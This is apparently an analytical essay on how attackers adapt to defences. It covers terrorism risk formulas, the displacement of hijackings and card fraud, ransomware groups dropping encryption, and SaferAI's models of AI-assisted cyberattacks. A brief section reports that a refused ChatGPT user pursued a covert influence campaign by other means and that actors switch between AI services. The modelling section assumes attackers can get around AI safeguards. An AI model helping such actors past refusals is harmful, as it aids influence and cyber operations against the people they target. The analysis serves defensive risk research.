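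This is true of the number of attempts, but the last column shows that the chance of a *successful* attack is higher than for an attacker who learns nothing. The research removes only the attempts that were going to fail. If failed attempts do little harm and give the police a chance to make arrests, the defender is worse off without those attempts. The argument for deterrence is stronger when the defences themselves make plans fail and the attacker can foresee this.

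### Robust optimisation

A defender often won't know which row of the table applies. Brown and Cox call the collection of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows an uncertainty set. Their remedy is robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst expected loss, over everything in that set, is smallest. Expected deaths in the example are:

| Defence | Attacker learns too little to matter | Attacker learns about B | Attacker learns about both | Worst case |
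|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Guard B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Guard both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding both has by far the best worst case, but it doubles the expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing useful.

A defender who estimates how likely the attacker is to do the research might decide differently. If the attacker will learn either nothing or about B, guarding B alone minimises expected deaths unless the chance of learning about B is above 62.5%. If the attacker will learn either nothing or about both plans, the threshold is only 23%. Robust optimisation does not require an estimate of that chance, which helps when nobody has a sound basis for one. Brown and Cox add that robust optimisation is often easier to compute than maximising expected utility. But someone still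 has to decide which attackers belong in the set, and if it contained only attackers who learn nothing, the robust choice would be to guard B.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar contrast for a defender dividing a limited budget among many sites. The best policy against chance events is to concentrate spending on the sites where it does the most good, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread it to lower the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

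The model is easiest to see in a later extension, Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*. With one kind of resource, site i would suffer damage bᵢ if undefended, and each unit spent there reduces the damage by aᵢ until none is left. If xᵢ is the amount spent and πᵢ is the fixed probability that the hazard strikes the site, the two problems are:

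Against chance: minimise the sum of πᵢ × (bᵢ − aᵢxᵢ)

Against strategy: minimise the largest value of (bᵢ − aᵢxᵢ)

Suppose three sites would suffer damage of 10, 8 and 4 if struck, and the chances of a natural hazard striking them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The defender has six units of protection, each of which reduces damage by 1.

| Allocation | Units at each site | Remaining damage | Expected damage from the hazard | Damage from an attacker who picks the worst site |
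|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 6, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 4 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Levelled | 4, 2, 0 | 6, 6, 4 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Proportional to undefended damage | 2.7, 2.2, 1.1 | 7.3, 5.8, 2.9 | 6.0 | 7.3 |

Against the hazard, each unit does the most good at the first site, so all six go there. Against an attacker, the defender lowers the two worst sites to the same level and gives the third nothing, because it is already less attractive than the others. The proportional allocation is not the best against either threat, partly because it spends money on the third site.

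Levelling the damage across sites is best even if the attacker can't see the defences. In the 2012 model, both sides choose at the same time, and the defender levels the damage because any site that would suffer more than the others would be a better target. But the attacker does need to know how much damage each site would suffer, and DHS had doubted that terrorists have that kind of knowledge.

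### Records that point the wrong way

In another example from Brown and Cox, the defender has plenty of data, with records of 2,111 past attacks by two methods, again called A and B. A succeeded 46% of the time and B only 11%, so the defender considers strengthening the defences against A. The attackers know that well-trained members carried out some of the attacks and ordinary members the rest, but the defender's records omit this.

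| Attackers | Successes with A | Rate | Successes with B | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 10 of 11 | 0.91 |
| Weak | 5 of 100 | 0.05 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.10 |
| All | 505 of 1,100 | 0.46 | 110 of 1,011 | 0.11 |

Method B works better than A for both strong and weak attackers, yet it looks much worse in the pooled records. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Strong attackers carried out 91% of the attacks with A, and weak attackers carried out 99% of those with B, so the pooled rates mostly reflect who used each method rather than how well it worked.

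Suppose better defences against A push all 1,100 of those attacks to B. Using the pooled rate for B, the defender would expect total successes to fall from 615 to about 230. But the attackers' skills don't change when they switch to B. At the separate rates for strong and weak attackers, the 1,000 strong attackers would succeed about 909 times and the 100 weak ones 10 times. With the 110 existing successes, the total would be about 1,029. The overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%, rather than fall to 11% as the defender expected.

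This error is more serious than the one in the first example because the defence makes matters worse. Even an analyst who foresees the switch to B can get its effect wrong without knowing how well the attackers who switch will do there.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the 11 strong attackers who used B. If they chose it only because they had found unusually good opportunities, the next thousand to use it might do much worse. The example also doesn't explain why strong attackers mostly used A if B nearly always worked for them. B may cost more or do less damage, in which case the number of successes alone is a poor measure of the harm.

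An analyst who could tell strong attackers from weak ones would avoid the reversal by giving each kind its own probabilities. A tree can have this structure, as the 2006 bioterrorism tree did by beginning with the type of group. But the analyst has to know which differences between attackers matter, and the records have to include those differences.

### Estimates that change what they estimate

If attackers can see the defender's estimates, the estimates can affect what happens. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to succeed, so he chooses the third. The attacks that the experts called most likely therefore don't happen. Moving the third attack to the top doesn't fix the ranking, because the attacker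 will then choose whichever attack has taken its place.

If an attacker does not know which attack would work and copies whichever one the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, the top-ranked attack will be the one attempted. Brown and Cox point out that a random ranking would then predict the attacker's choice as accurately as one from experts.

In *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk methods, Rassler, Clark and Morrow (2025) object that attackers would have to know how analysts had assigned the probabilities. They think the argument then becomes tautological and ends in the conclusion that nobody should calculate probabilities. The first point is fair for these two examples. DHS classified its 2006 assessment, and although an attacker might infer some of the priorities from visible defences, these would reveal much less than the ranking itself. But secrecy doesn't remove the problem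 in the examples with A and B, where the attacker never sees the defender's estimates. Those examples also don't imply that analysts should stop calculating probabilities, since analysts can improve their estimates by working out what the attacker might learn.

Brown and Cox give another example that does not involve a leak. An attacker checks each day how likely an attack is to succeed and attacks only if the chance is above some threshold. Suppose the daily chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time, while one with a threshold of 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The target is the same in both cases, but its vulnerability depends on the attacker's patience, so a success rate estimated from past attacks would be too low for an attacker who became more patient.

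### The risk formula

Brown and Cox's examples extend the criticism in Cox's earlier paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). Cox argued that the formula does not adjust for correlations between its factors, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added across targets, and that defenders cannot use the scores to work out how best to allocate defences. He also thought the numbers for all three factors were inherently subjective and ambiguous. He favoured models that compute the attacker's best response instead.

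A defender who ignores the correlation between threat and vulnerability can rank targets in the wrong order. Suppose an attack on site A would succeed with probability 0.9 on half of all nights and 0.1 on the others, and attackers come on every high-probability night and no others. Multiplying the average threat of 0.5 by the average vulnerability of 0.5 gives 0.25, but the true chance of a successful attack on a given night is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. At site B, threat is 0.5 and vulnerability is always 0.6, so the chance is 0.30. A defender using the averages would rank site B as more dangerous, although a successful attack is more likely at site A.

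A correct ranking of sites by expected loss can still be a poor guide to spending. A site with an expected loss of 100 ranks above one with an expected loss of 60. But if the same money would cut the loss by 5% at the first site and by half at the second, it would save 5 at the first and 30 at the second.

The National Academies review of 2010 drew on this work when it found that the product was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism risk. It distinguished dependence from feedback, two problems that critics of the formula often treat as one. Analysts can handle dependence with conditional probabilities, such as the vulnerability of 0.9 on the nights when attackers come. Feedback, in which a choice that affects one factor changes the others, is harder to represent. If guards eliminate the weak nights, the attackers may go to the second site, and the original three numbers contain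 no information about that. Norman Rasmussen, who had led the reactor safety study, had cautioned in 1976 that its assumption of random failures was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in *Letter to the Editor*, in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*, that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations the 2010 article had already identified. They considered it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts take terrorists' knowledge into account, and complained that "simple toy examples" did not prove that the proposed methods would scale up. They also objected to Brown and Cox's claim, drawn from Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, that experts' probabilities for such events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses.

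Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. This reply is strong for the example with pooled records, where the analysts don't know that the distinction between strong and weak attackers matters. It is weaker for plans A and B, because the defender can calculate a 40% chance that the attacker's research will lead to plan A without knowing what the research will reveal. Brown and Cox did this calculation themselves, and they accepted in their original article that analysts can model an attacker's future information. An analyst who considers what terrorists might find out could reach the same figure, as Ezell and Collins suggested. Neither side offered evidence on whether analysts usually consider this.

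On forecasting, Ezell and Collins pointed to a Pentagon-funded crisis warning system with target standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. In reply, Brown and Cox cited an evaluation of the system, which had found that naive models could come close to those standards. The models used little more than whether a crisis was already under way, the size of the population and the presence of mountains. They did well because most situations continue, but they missed every case in which a conflict began or ended. A forecast that attackers will keep using their usual method could also score well but fail when they switched.

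Brown and Cox answered the complaint about toy examples by saying, correctly, that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their examples disprove the claim that better estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence always lead to better defences, but not the 2010 article's claim that the formula is a "useful first-order indicator" of risk, because an indicator can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Brown and Cox replied that nobody had shown the formula to do better than chance. Ezell and Collins also had a fair point about scale. The rejoinder states that "better risk analysis is easy", but Brown and his colleagues could not have applied their own three-level model to the full bioterrorism tree without heavy simplification.

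An invented example can show that an error is possible and how it arises, but not how large it is in practice, because its author chose the numbers. That depends on how much real attackers learn, how readily they switch, and how far the estimates influence spending. For example, in most of its 2008 grant programmes, the US emergency management agency, FEMA, set vulnerability at 1.0 for every applicant and gave threat only 20% of the weight in its risk score. The National Academies found that the calculation came close to using population in place of risk. A better estimate of what attackers would do could therefore hardly have changed where that money went.

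## How often attackers change method when defences change

The best records of how readily real attackers switch methods come from airport screening and payment cards, because in both cases the defence began on a known date and someone was already counting several kinds of attack. Both show a good deal of switching, but research on ordinary crime and on terrorists' choice of weapons suggests less.

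### Metal detectors

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports in other countries did the same. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied the effect using quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, which predicts each type of attack from the recent history of every type, and added a variable that switches on when a policy begins. They could then test whether kidnappings, for example, changed when the detectors arrived, after allowing for how the types of attack usually move together.

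Skyjackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after the detectors arrived, but assassinations rose, and so did other kinds of hostage-taking. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990), an earlier study by two of the same economists and a colleague, also found fewer skyjackings and more hostage-taking of other kinds. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that kidnappings and other hostage-taking replaced skyjackings about one for one.

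Attackers had reason to switch to kidnapping, which can bring a ransom, the release of prisoners and heavy press coverage, as skyjacking can, without requiring anyone to pass a metal detector. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, date most of the change to the three years after January 1973. They also report that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than skyjackings, so the replacement attacks may have done more harm per incident. They describe a similar change after the United States fortified its embassies in 1976 and 1985, when attacks on embassy grounds fell and attacks on American diplomats elsewhere rose.

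A systematic review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley in 2006 pooled five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention programmes, gives the results:

| Type of attack | Change per unit of time | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | Yes |
| Other attacks, including bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking | +6.8 | Yes |
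| All together | No clear change | No |

Taken at face value, the increase in other attacks cancelled the whole benefit of the 6.25 fewer hijackings. A model with fixed stage probabilities would have included only the fall in hijackings.

I would not put much weight on the exact match, though.

 

Four of the five studies used data collected between 1968 and 1988, so they are closer to one experiment analysed several times than to five separate ones. None had a comparison group, and other things changed at the same time. In February 1973, for instance, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers. A statistically insignificant total is also compatible with a modest net fall or rise. Public Safety Canada, summarising the same review, notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The fall in hijackings is well supported, but the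 size of the substitution is much less certain.

Some attackers also returned to skyjacking, which rose again between 1978 and 1981 after hijackers found ways around the screening. Many who hijacked US domestic flights at the start of the 1980s wanted asylum in Cuba, and a kidnapping would not have helped them get it. A person who wants to reach a particular country has fewer alternative methods than a group that wants publicity.

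### Chip cards in Britain

The data on payment card fraud are better. A magnetic stripe carries the same verification code for every purchase, so a criminal who copies the stripe can make a working counterfeit. A chip can generate a new code each time, which makes copied data much less useful. Chips don't protect purchases made online, by phone or by post, where the seller never sees the card.

British banks introduced chip cards with PINs between October 2003 and early 2006. The table gives annual fraud losses on UK-issued cards in millions of pounds. The figures up to 2010 are industry statistics that Electronic Payments International and PYMNTS reprinted, except for the 2010 figure for lost and stolen cards, which is from King's *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (2019). Later figures are from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

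| Year | Counterfeit cards | Lost or stolen cards | Remote purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 114.4 | 150.8 |
| 2005 | 96.8 | 89.0 | 183.2 |
| 2008 | 169.8 | 54.1 | 328.4 |
| 2010 | 47.6 | 44.2 | 226.9 |
| 2016 | 36.9 | 96.3 | 432.3 |
| 2018 | 16.3 | 95.1 | 506.4 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 109.8 | 423.5 |

In the first year, losses on counterfeit, lost and stolen cards fell by £58 million and losses on remote purchases rose by £32 million. This looks like partial switching. But counterfeiting then rose again, and by 2008, when nearly every British wallet held a chip card, it was well above its 2004 level.

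Sullivan, in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*, explains that the new chip cards kept their magnetic stripes so that they would work in older machines. Criminals therefore kept using counterfeit cards but moved to places where those machines remained, especially abroad. An analyst who modelled only British shops would have missed this path.

Criminals had moved to counterfeit and remote fraud, where defences were weaker. Both types of fraud then fell together, and total card losses dropped from £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011. Sullivan gives two reasons: more shops and cash machines in mainland Europe had begun to read chips, and more British online merchants were asking customers to authenticate themselves. In surveys, the share of merchants accepting the main authentication system rose from 25% in 2007 to at least 59% in 2011.

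The later figures are weaker evidence of switching. Remote fraud rose by about £280 million between 2010 and 2018, while counterfeit fraud fell by only £31 million, so displaced counterfeiters can't account for most of the rise. People were also buying far more online, which gave criminals more to steal even if none of them changed method. Across all cards, UK Finance's ratio of fraud to spending fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025.

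### Chip cards elsewhere

The United States switched to chip cards later. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of the value of in-person card payments between 2015 and 2016, while counterfeit fraud fell from $3.05 billion to $2.62 billion. It also gives the fraud rate for each channel, so the growth of online shopping can be separated from the change in fraud by calculating how much fraud there would have been in 2016 if spending had grown as it did but fraud rates had stayed the same.

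| Fraud, in billions of dollars | 2015 | 2016 at the 2015 fraud rates | 2016, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 3.68 | 3.79 | 2.91 |
| Remote | 3.40 | 3.77 | 4.57 |

In-person fraud was about $0.88 billion lower than it would have been at the old rate, and remote fraud was about $0.80 billion higher. On this calculation, the extra remote fraud offset about 90% of the fall in in-person fraud. That would be close to complete switching, but the estimate covers a single year, and Gerdes and colleagues warn that two years of data allow only limited inferences. Remote fraud rates had also been rising between 2012 and 2015, before most Americans had chip cards, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

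Chip cards did not curb counterfeit fraud in the United States as they did in Britain. Kansas City Fed data on debit cards show that, on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the counterfeit fraud rate did not fall between 2015 and 2021, and in 2023 it was still $8 for every $10,000 of in-person spending. The remote fraud rate kept rising over the longer period. Since counterfeit fraud did not fall, criminals switching from it to remote fraud cannot fully explain the rise in remote fraud.

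In Australia, card counterfeiters kept using their method while part of it still worked. Shops there had strong incentives to accept chip cards from 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016. King found that counterfeit fraud increased in the meantime, because criminals could still use counterfeit cards at cash machines, and then fell sharply in 2017.

In France, remote purchases made up 8.4% of the value of card payments in 2011 but 61% of card fraud. By 2017, nearly all French cardholders had stronger authentication for online purchases, and 73% of merchants supported it. Total card fraud fell by nearly 10% that year, while cheque fraud rose by 9%, to €296 million. Some criminals may have switched from card fraud to cheque fraud, though nobody traced them.

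British data may show a similar shift. Between 2020 and 2025, annual losses from fraud in which someone other than the victim makes the payment fell by £80 million, while losses from fraud in which criminals persuade the victim to pay rose by £156 million. Within the second group, banks have had more success against scams that redirect a payment meant for a genuine recipient. Losses from fake investments, purchases, romances and advance fees reached £437 million in 2025, up 35% in a year. UK Finance cautions that victims can take years to notice an investment or romance scam, so some of these frauds began well before 2025.

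When banks added one-time passcodes, the criminals who stayed with remote purchase fraud began tricking customers into revealing the codes. The average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. This is targeted investment rather than path switching, because the criminals put their effort into the stage that had become hardest.

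All of these figures count losses, and they are not broken down by individual criminal. When one column falls and another rises, the same people may have changed method, or counterfeiters may have retired while a new group took up online fraud. The difference may not matter to a bank estimating next year's losses, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to apply the rate of switching to a different kind of attacker.

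### Ransomware without encryption

Ransomware groups traditionally encrypted a victim's files and demanded payment for the key. Many later began stealing the data as well and threatening to publish it, and some now skip the encryption. One of these, BianLian, moved mainly to theft around January 2023 and exclusively to theft around January 2024, according to a joint advisory from US and Australian cyber agencies updated in November 2024. In January 2023, the security company Avast released a free tool for recovering files that BianLian had encrypted. The timing suggests that BianLian was responding to the tool, but one group's history can't show how common such responses are.

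The security company Sophos's survey *The State of Ransomware 2025* found that, among organisations hit by ransomware, the share whose data the attackers encrypted fell from 70% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. The share that faced a ransom demand without encryption rose from 3% to 6%. Most of the fall in encryption came from attacks that victims stopped before encryption. Some attackers did switch to extortion without encryption that year, but the shift was small, at least among the organisations surveyed. Even so, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) takes its baseline partly from past cases, and such a baseline can become outdated as criminals change methods.

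### Moving between AI services

When an AI company refuses a request or closes an account, it defends only one of the routes an attacker could take. OpenAI's threat report of February 2026 describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI also observed that such actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

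The published cases are evidence that an operation can continue after losing one service, but they don't establish how often this happens. A company usually can't track people after banning them. It learns about those who return or mention other tools, but not about those who give up or quietly move elsewhere. The published cases could therefore overstate or understate how often actors switch. Measuring the rate would require matching records of the same actors across several companies.

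Switching between AI services is also easier for an attacker than most of the changes described above, because someone who can write a request for one chatbot can write it for another. If the new service is worse at the task, the first service's refusal has still reduced the attacker's chance of success.

### Evidence that attackers stay put

After decades of studying displacement, most criminologists no longer expect crime simply to move. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks, lighting and surveillance. Of the 574 observations of whether crime had moved, 26% showed displacement. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover. Where the researchers could compare effect sizes, displacement tended to be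 smaller than the original reduction.

Weisburd and colleagues (2006), in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, tested directly whether policing one area pushes crime into nearby ones. Police in Jersey City concentrated on one area known for prostitution and another known for drug dealing, while the researchers monitored the surrounding streets. Crime did not move into those streets, and if anything it fell there too. Offenders said in interviews that moving took effort and was risky, and that they preferred places where they knew the customers and the competition.

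These results are a serious problem for a model in which every attacker takes the best remaining path. They are less of a problem for the card figures, because most of the evaluations measured whether crime moved to nearby places, which would not detect a burglar who took up online fraud. Many of the offenders were also opportunists, and a group that has spent months planning an attack has more reason to look for another method.

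Terrorists also seem to stick to familiar methods. The terrorism historian Bruce Hoffman has long argued that most groups are politically radical but conservative in their methods, relying on guns and bombs because they know how to use them. Consistent with this, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that bombings made up over half of transnational terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2021, a period that includes the introduction of airport screening, two rounds of embassy fortification and the security measures that followed September 2001.

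The share of bombings can stay stable even when groups change targets, since they can use the same weapon against a different one. But a stable share fits the metal detector studies rather well. The groups that gave up skyjacking turned to kidnappings and assassinations, which terrorists already knew how to carry out, rather than to an unfamiliar technology.

### When the alternative takes skill

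The cases with the most switching are those where the alternative requires little new skill. A person with stolen card details can use them online with little training, and a group that can seize an aeroplane can probably seize a building. Where the alternative requires a scarce skill, few attackers can switch even if they know it is better, so the observed rate of switching is low.

In the earlier two-path example, a defence cut the chance of success on path one from 0.10 to 0.01 and left the chance on path two at 0.08. Suppose 100 attackers start on path one, but only some have the skill that path two requires.

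| Attackers with the skill | Switch to path two | Stay on path one | Expected successes | Reduction from the original 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 1.7 | 83% |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 5.2 | 48% |

An analyst who collected data in the first situation would find that 10% of attackers switch, and could reasonably treat that rate as a fact about attackers. If another 50 attackers then learned the skill, the 10% estimate would be far too low, even though the attackers' goals and the defences had not changed.

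AI assistance might have this effect, since it can explain unfamiliar subjects and answer a beginner's questions. This is an inference from the cases above, not a measured result. The nearest thing to evidence is a claim by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, in their foreword to the UK Finance report. They say that AI lowers barriers for criminals, but give no figures on whether criminals who use AI change method more often.

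The inference could also fail. Explanations help only if attackers avoid the second path because they lack knowledge. Advice may change little if the obstacle is equipment, money, trusted accomplices or skill that comes only with practice. An attacker with better help might also use it to get past the new defence on the familiar path, as the card criminals did with passcodes. The rate of switching would then fall while the risk rose.

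## Quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Several groups have estimated how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks. The most detailed estimates come from nine models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, in a project led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI. In these models, AI can change how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed at each stage and how much damage they do, but not which path they take.

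### Nine scenarios

Each model covers one type of attacker, target and attack. The team graded attackers on an existing five-level scale, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. The last column compares the estimated risk when attackers use the AI available in October 2025 to the estimated risk when they use no AI.

| Scenario | Attacker level | Target | Risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
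| Phishing | 1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Higher |
| Data breach | 2 | The same | Higher |
| Theft and sale of logins | 2 | The same | Higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | The same | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Small firms | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Large firms | Lower |
| Sabotage | 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| Sabotage | 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Higher |
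| Espionage | 5 | Government, defence and communications | Lower |

The team favoured attacks that were already common, that suited the attacker's level and that AI seemed likely to affect. For example, it excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because it considered them unrealistic. This is sensible for estimating present risk, but it leaves out attacks that are rare only because few people can carry them out, and newly capable attackers might switch to those.

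Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by 20%, the expected damage roughly doubles to $207 million, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

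### Up to 14 stages on one path

Murray and colleagues divide an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics. Each tactic is an objective, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, so the attacker has to succeed at every tactic included. If an attacker needs the same tactic several times, the expert gives one probability covering all the uses.

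When a tactic includes several techniques that an attacker can try in the same attack, and only one needs to work, the models combine their success probabilities with an "OR" rule. For two independent techniques that each work 30% of the time, the combined probability is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51. If a defence cuts the first technique's success rate to 5%, the combined probability is still 0.335, because the attacker can fall back on the second. The models use a different rule, "CHOICE", when the attacker can try only one of the techniques. The team does not explain how the attacker chooses, and nothing in the models makes the choice depend on the defences.

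Experts estimate each tactic's probability on the assumption that the attacker succeeded at the previous one. The team argues that this is enough, since failure at any tactic ends the attack. That is right if experts take success at the previous tactic to mean that the attacker also passed every earlier one. An expert who considers only the previous tactic will miss some of the dependence between stages. In the earlier example, where the attacker's AI assistant was equally likely to be good or poor, the chance of passing three stages was 0.365. The narrower reading gives a close figure, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.336. Over ten stages, though, it gives 0.084, while the correct figure is 0.174.

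Every estimate in the models is also conditional on how capable the AI is, which protects better against this error. Once an expert knows whether the assistant in that example is good or poor, the stages are independent and their probabilities can simply be multiplied. The models therefore account reasonably well for AI as a shared cause of success.

The team considered using attack trees, which show several ways of reaching the attacker's goal, but gave three reasons against them: a tree would have to treat one computer network as typical of thousands of different ones, there is little data about specific networks, and experts might be unable to supply all the probabilities. Even the single path for ransomware against small firms has ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then do it again in a second round.

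The simpler design makes each question harder, because an expert has to imagine every occasion on which the attacker might need a tactic and combine them in one number. The team accepts that this may have made the estimates worse. The design may also hide some path switching inside a stage. If the probability of getting into a network covers every way in, it already includes attackers who switch from one way to another. But that probability is based on the defences the expert had in mind, and it does not change when the defences change.

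### From benchmark scores to risk

In the baseline, attackers have either no AI or AI too weak to solve even the easiest of the team's test tasks. Most of the baseline statistics are a few years old, so they largely predate criminals' widespread use of AI. One cybersecurity specialist reviewed each baseline model.

The team measured AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and selected five from each benchmark. For each task, experts estimated the factor assuming that attackers had an AI system able to do that task and all the easier ones. These estimates form a scale on which one can look up a new AI system's score.

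Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so experts had to extrapolate from technical tasks. Phishing, the scenario that depends most on deception, had the largest estimated increase at the October 2025 level.

Google DeepMind's framework focuses on how much AI cuts an attack's cost. In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues explain that they estimate probabilities instead because they think probability may apply to more kinds of risk.

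The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to give estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms, and nine took part. They discussed their initial estimates in a workshop run by superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and revised them afterward. The team did not ask about stages with a baseline probability of at least 85%, because raising one of these to 100% could increase the overall chance of success by at most 18%.

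Human experts were too scarce for the other eight scenarios, so the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A computer then turned each best guess and range into a probability distribution. In each run of the simulation, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Because each run uses only one expert, it reflects that expert's pessimism about several factors in all of them. The 2006 bioterrorism assessment drew the probability for every branch independently, which lost these correlations.

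### Higher risk in seven scenarios

The October 2025 level corresponds to an AI system that completes 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. At that level, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose significantly again at "saturation", a modelled level at which AI can complete every task in both benchmarks.

AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure. For sabotage of large infrastructure sites, they thought the AI of October 2025 could not help much with the most sophisticated exploits (code that uses software flaws), but AI at saturation probably could. This is the bottleneck effect from the earlier example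 with stage probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

The falls in the other two scenarios are less convincing. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated experts often wrote that current AI would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average without any change in the best guess. For factors such as the number of attackers, the models calculate the average as

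(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

If the baseline has a best guess of 10 and a range from 1 to 100, its average is 23.5. If a simulated expert also guesses 10 but gives a range from 5 to 15, the average is 10. The narrower range alone cuts the factor by more than half. The same effect may have made some of the seven increases too small.

Human and simulated experts can be compared in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The humans' estimates implied much larger increases in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if three quantities are each half as large, their product is one eighth as large.

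The nine humans disagreed widely about quantities, so their higher total is not necessarily closer to the truth. Still, eight of the nine models depend entirely on the kind of estimator that gave the lower total, and both falls come from those eight models.

There is little real-world data to check these models against. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues point out that numbers at least make errors easier to notice. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the recorded damage stays flat, someone can investigate why. One possible explanation, though, is that defenders reacted, which the models leave out.

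### What can adapt

The models include some of the ways attackers respond to AI, but hardly any of the ways they respond to defences.

| Response | How the models treat it |
|---|---|
| More people attack because AI makes it easier | Experts estimate the number of attackers at each AI level |
| Attackers try more often | Experts estimate attempts at each AI level |
| AI strengthens a weak stage | Experts estimate most stages again at each AI level |
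| Attackers fall back on another technique | Only within a tactic that uses the "OR" rule |
| Attackers move to another path or type of attack | Left out |
| Defenders react, and attackers react to them | Left out |

Murray and colleagues discuss most of these omissions. They left out defenders' reactions because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would. They also assumed that attackers could get around AI companies' safeguards, because determined users could still do so at the time. Both choices raise the estimates, while modelling only one attack path lowers them, because an attacker who fails on that path cannot try another.

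The team notes that the ransomware groups Cl0p and BianLian increasingly steal data without encrypting it. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of reaching the data, an 80% chance of then stealing it and a 50% chance of encrypting it after that. A model that requires both theft and encryption gives a success probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. An attacker willing to demand money for the stolen data alone succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. These extra successes may do less damage, but the model would count them as failures and record none. The team's answer to such changes is to keep updating and replacing the models, which works only after someone has noticed the change.

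The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions and considers the results more useful for comparisons, such as ranking risks. It suggests that security teams could use them to see where AI helps attackers most. As with the 2006 assessment, choosing defences requires a model of how attackers switch, although ranking current risks does not. If better security halved the success rate of ransomware against small firms, the model of those attacks would show half the risk, and the other eight models would not change.

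### Moving to larger targets

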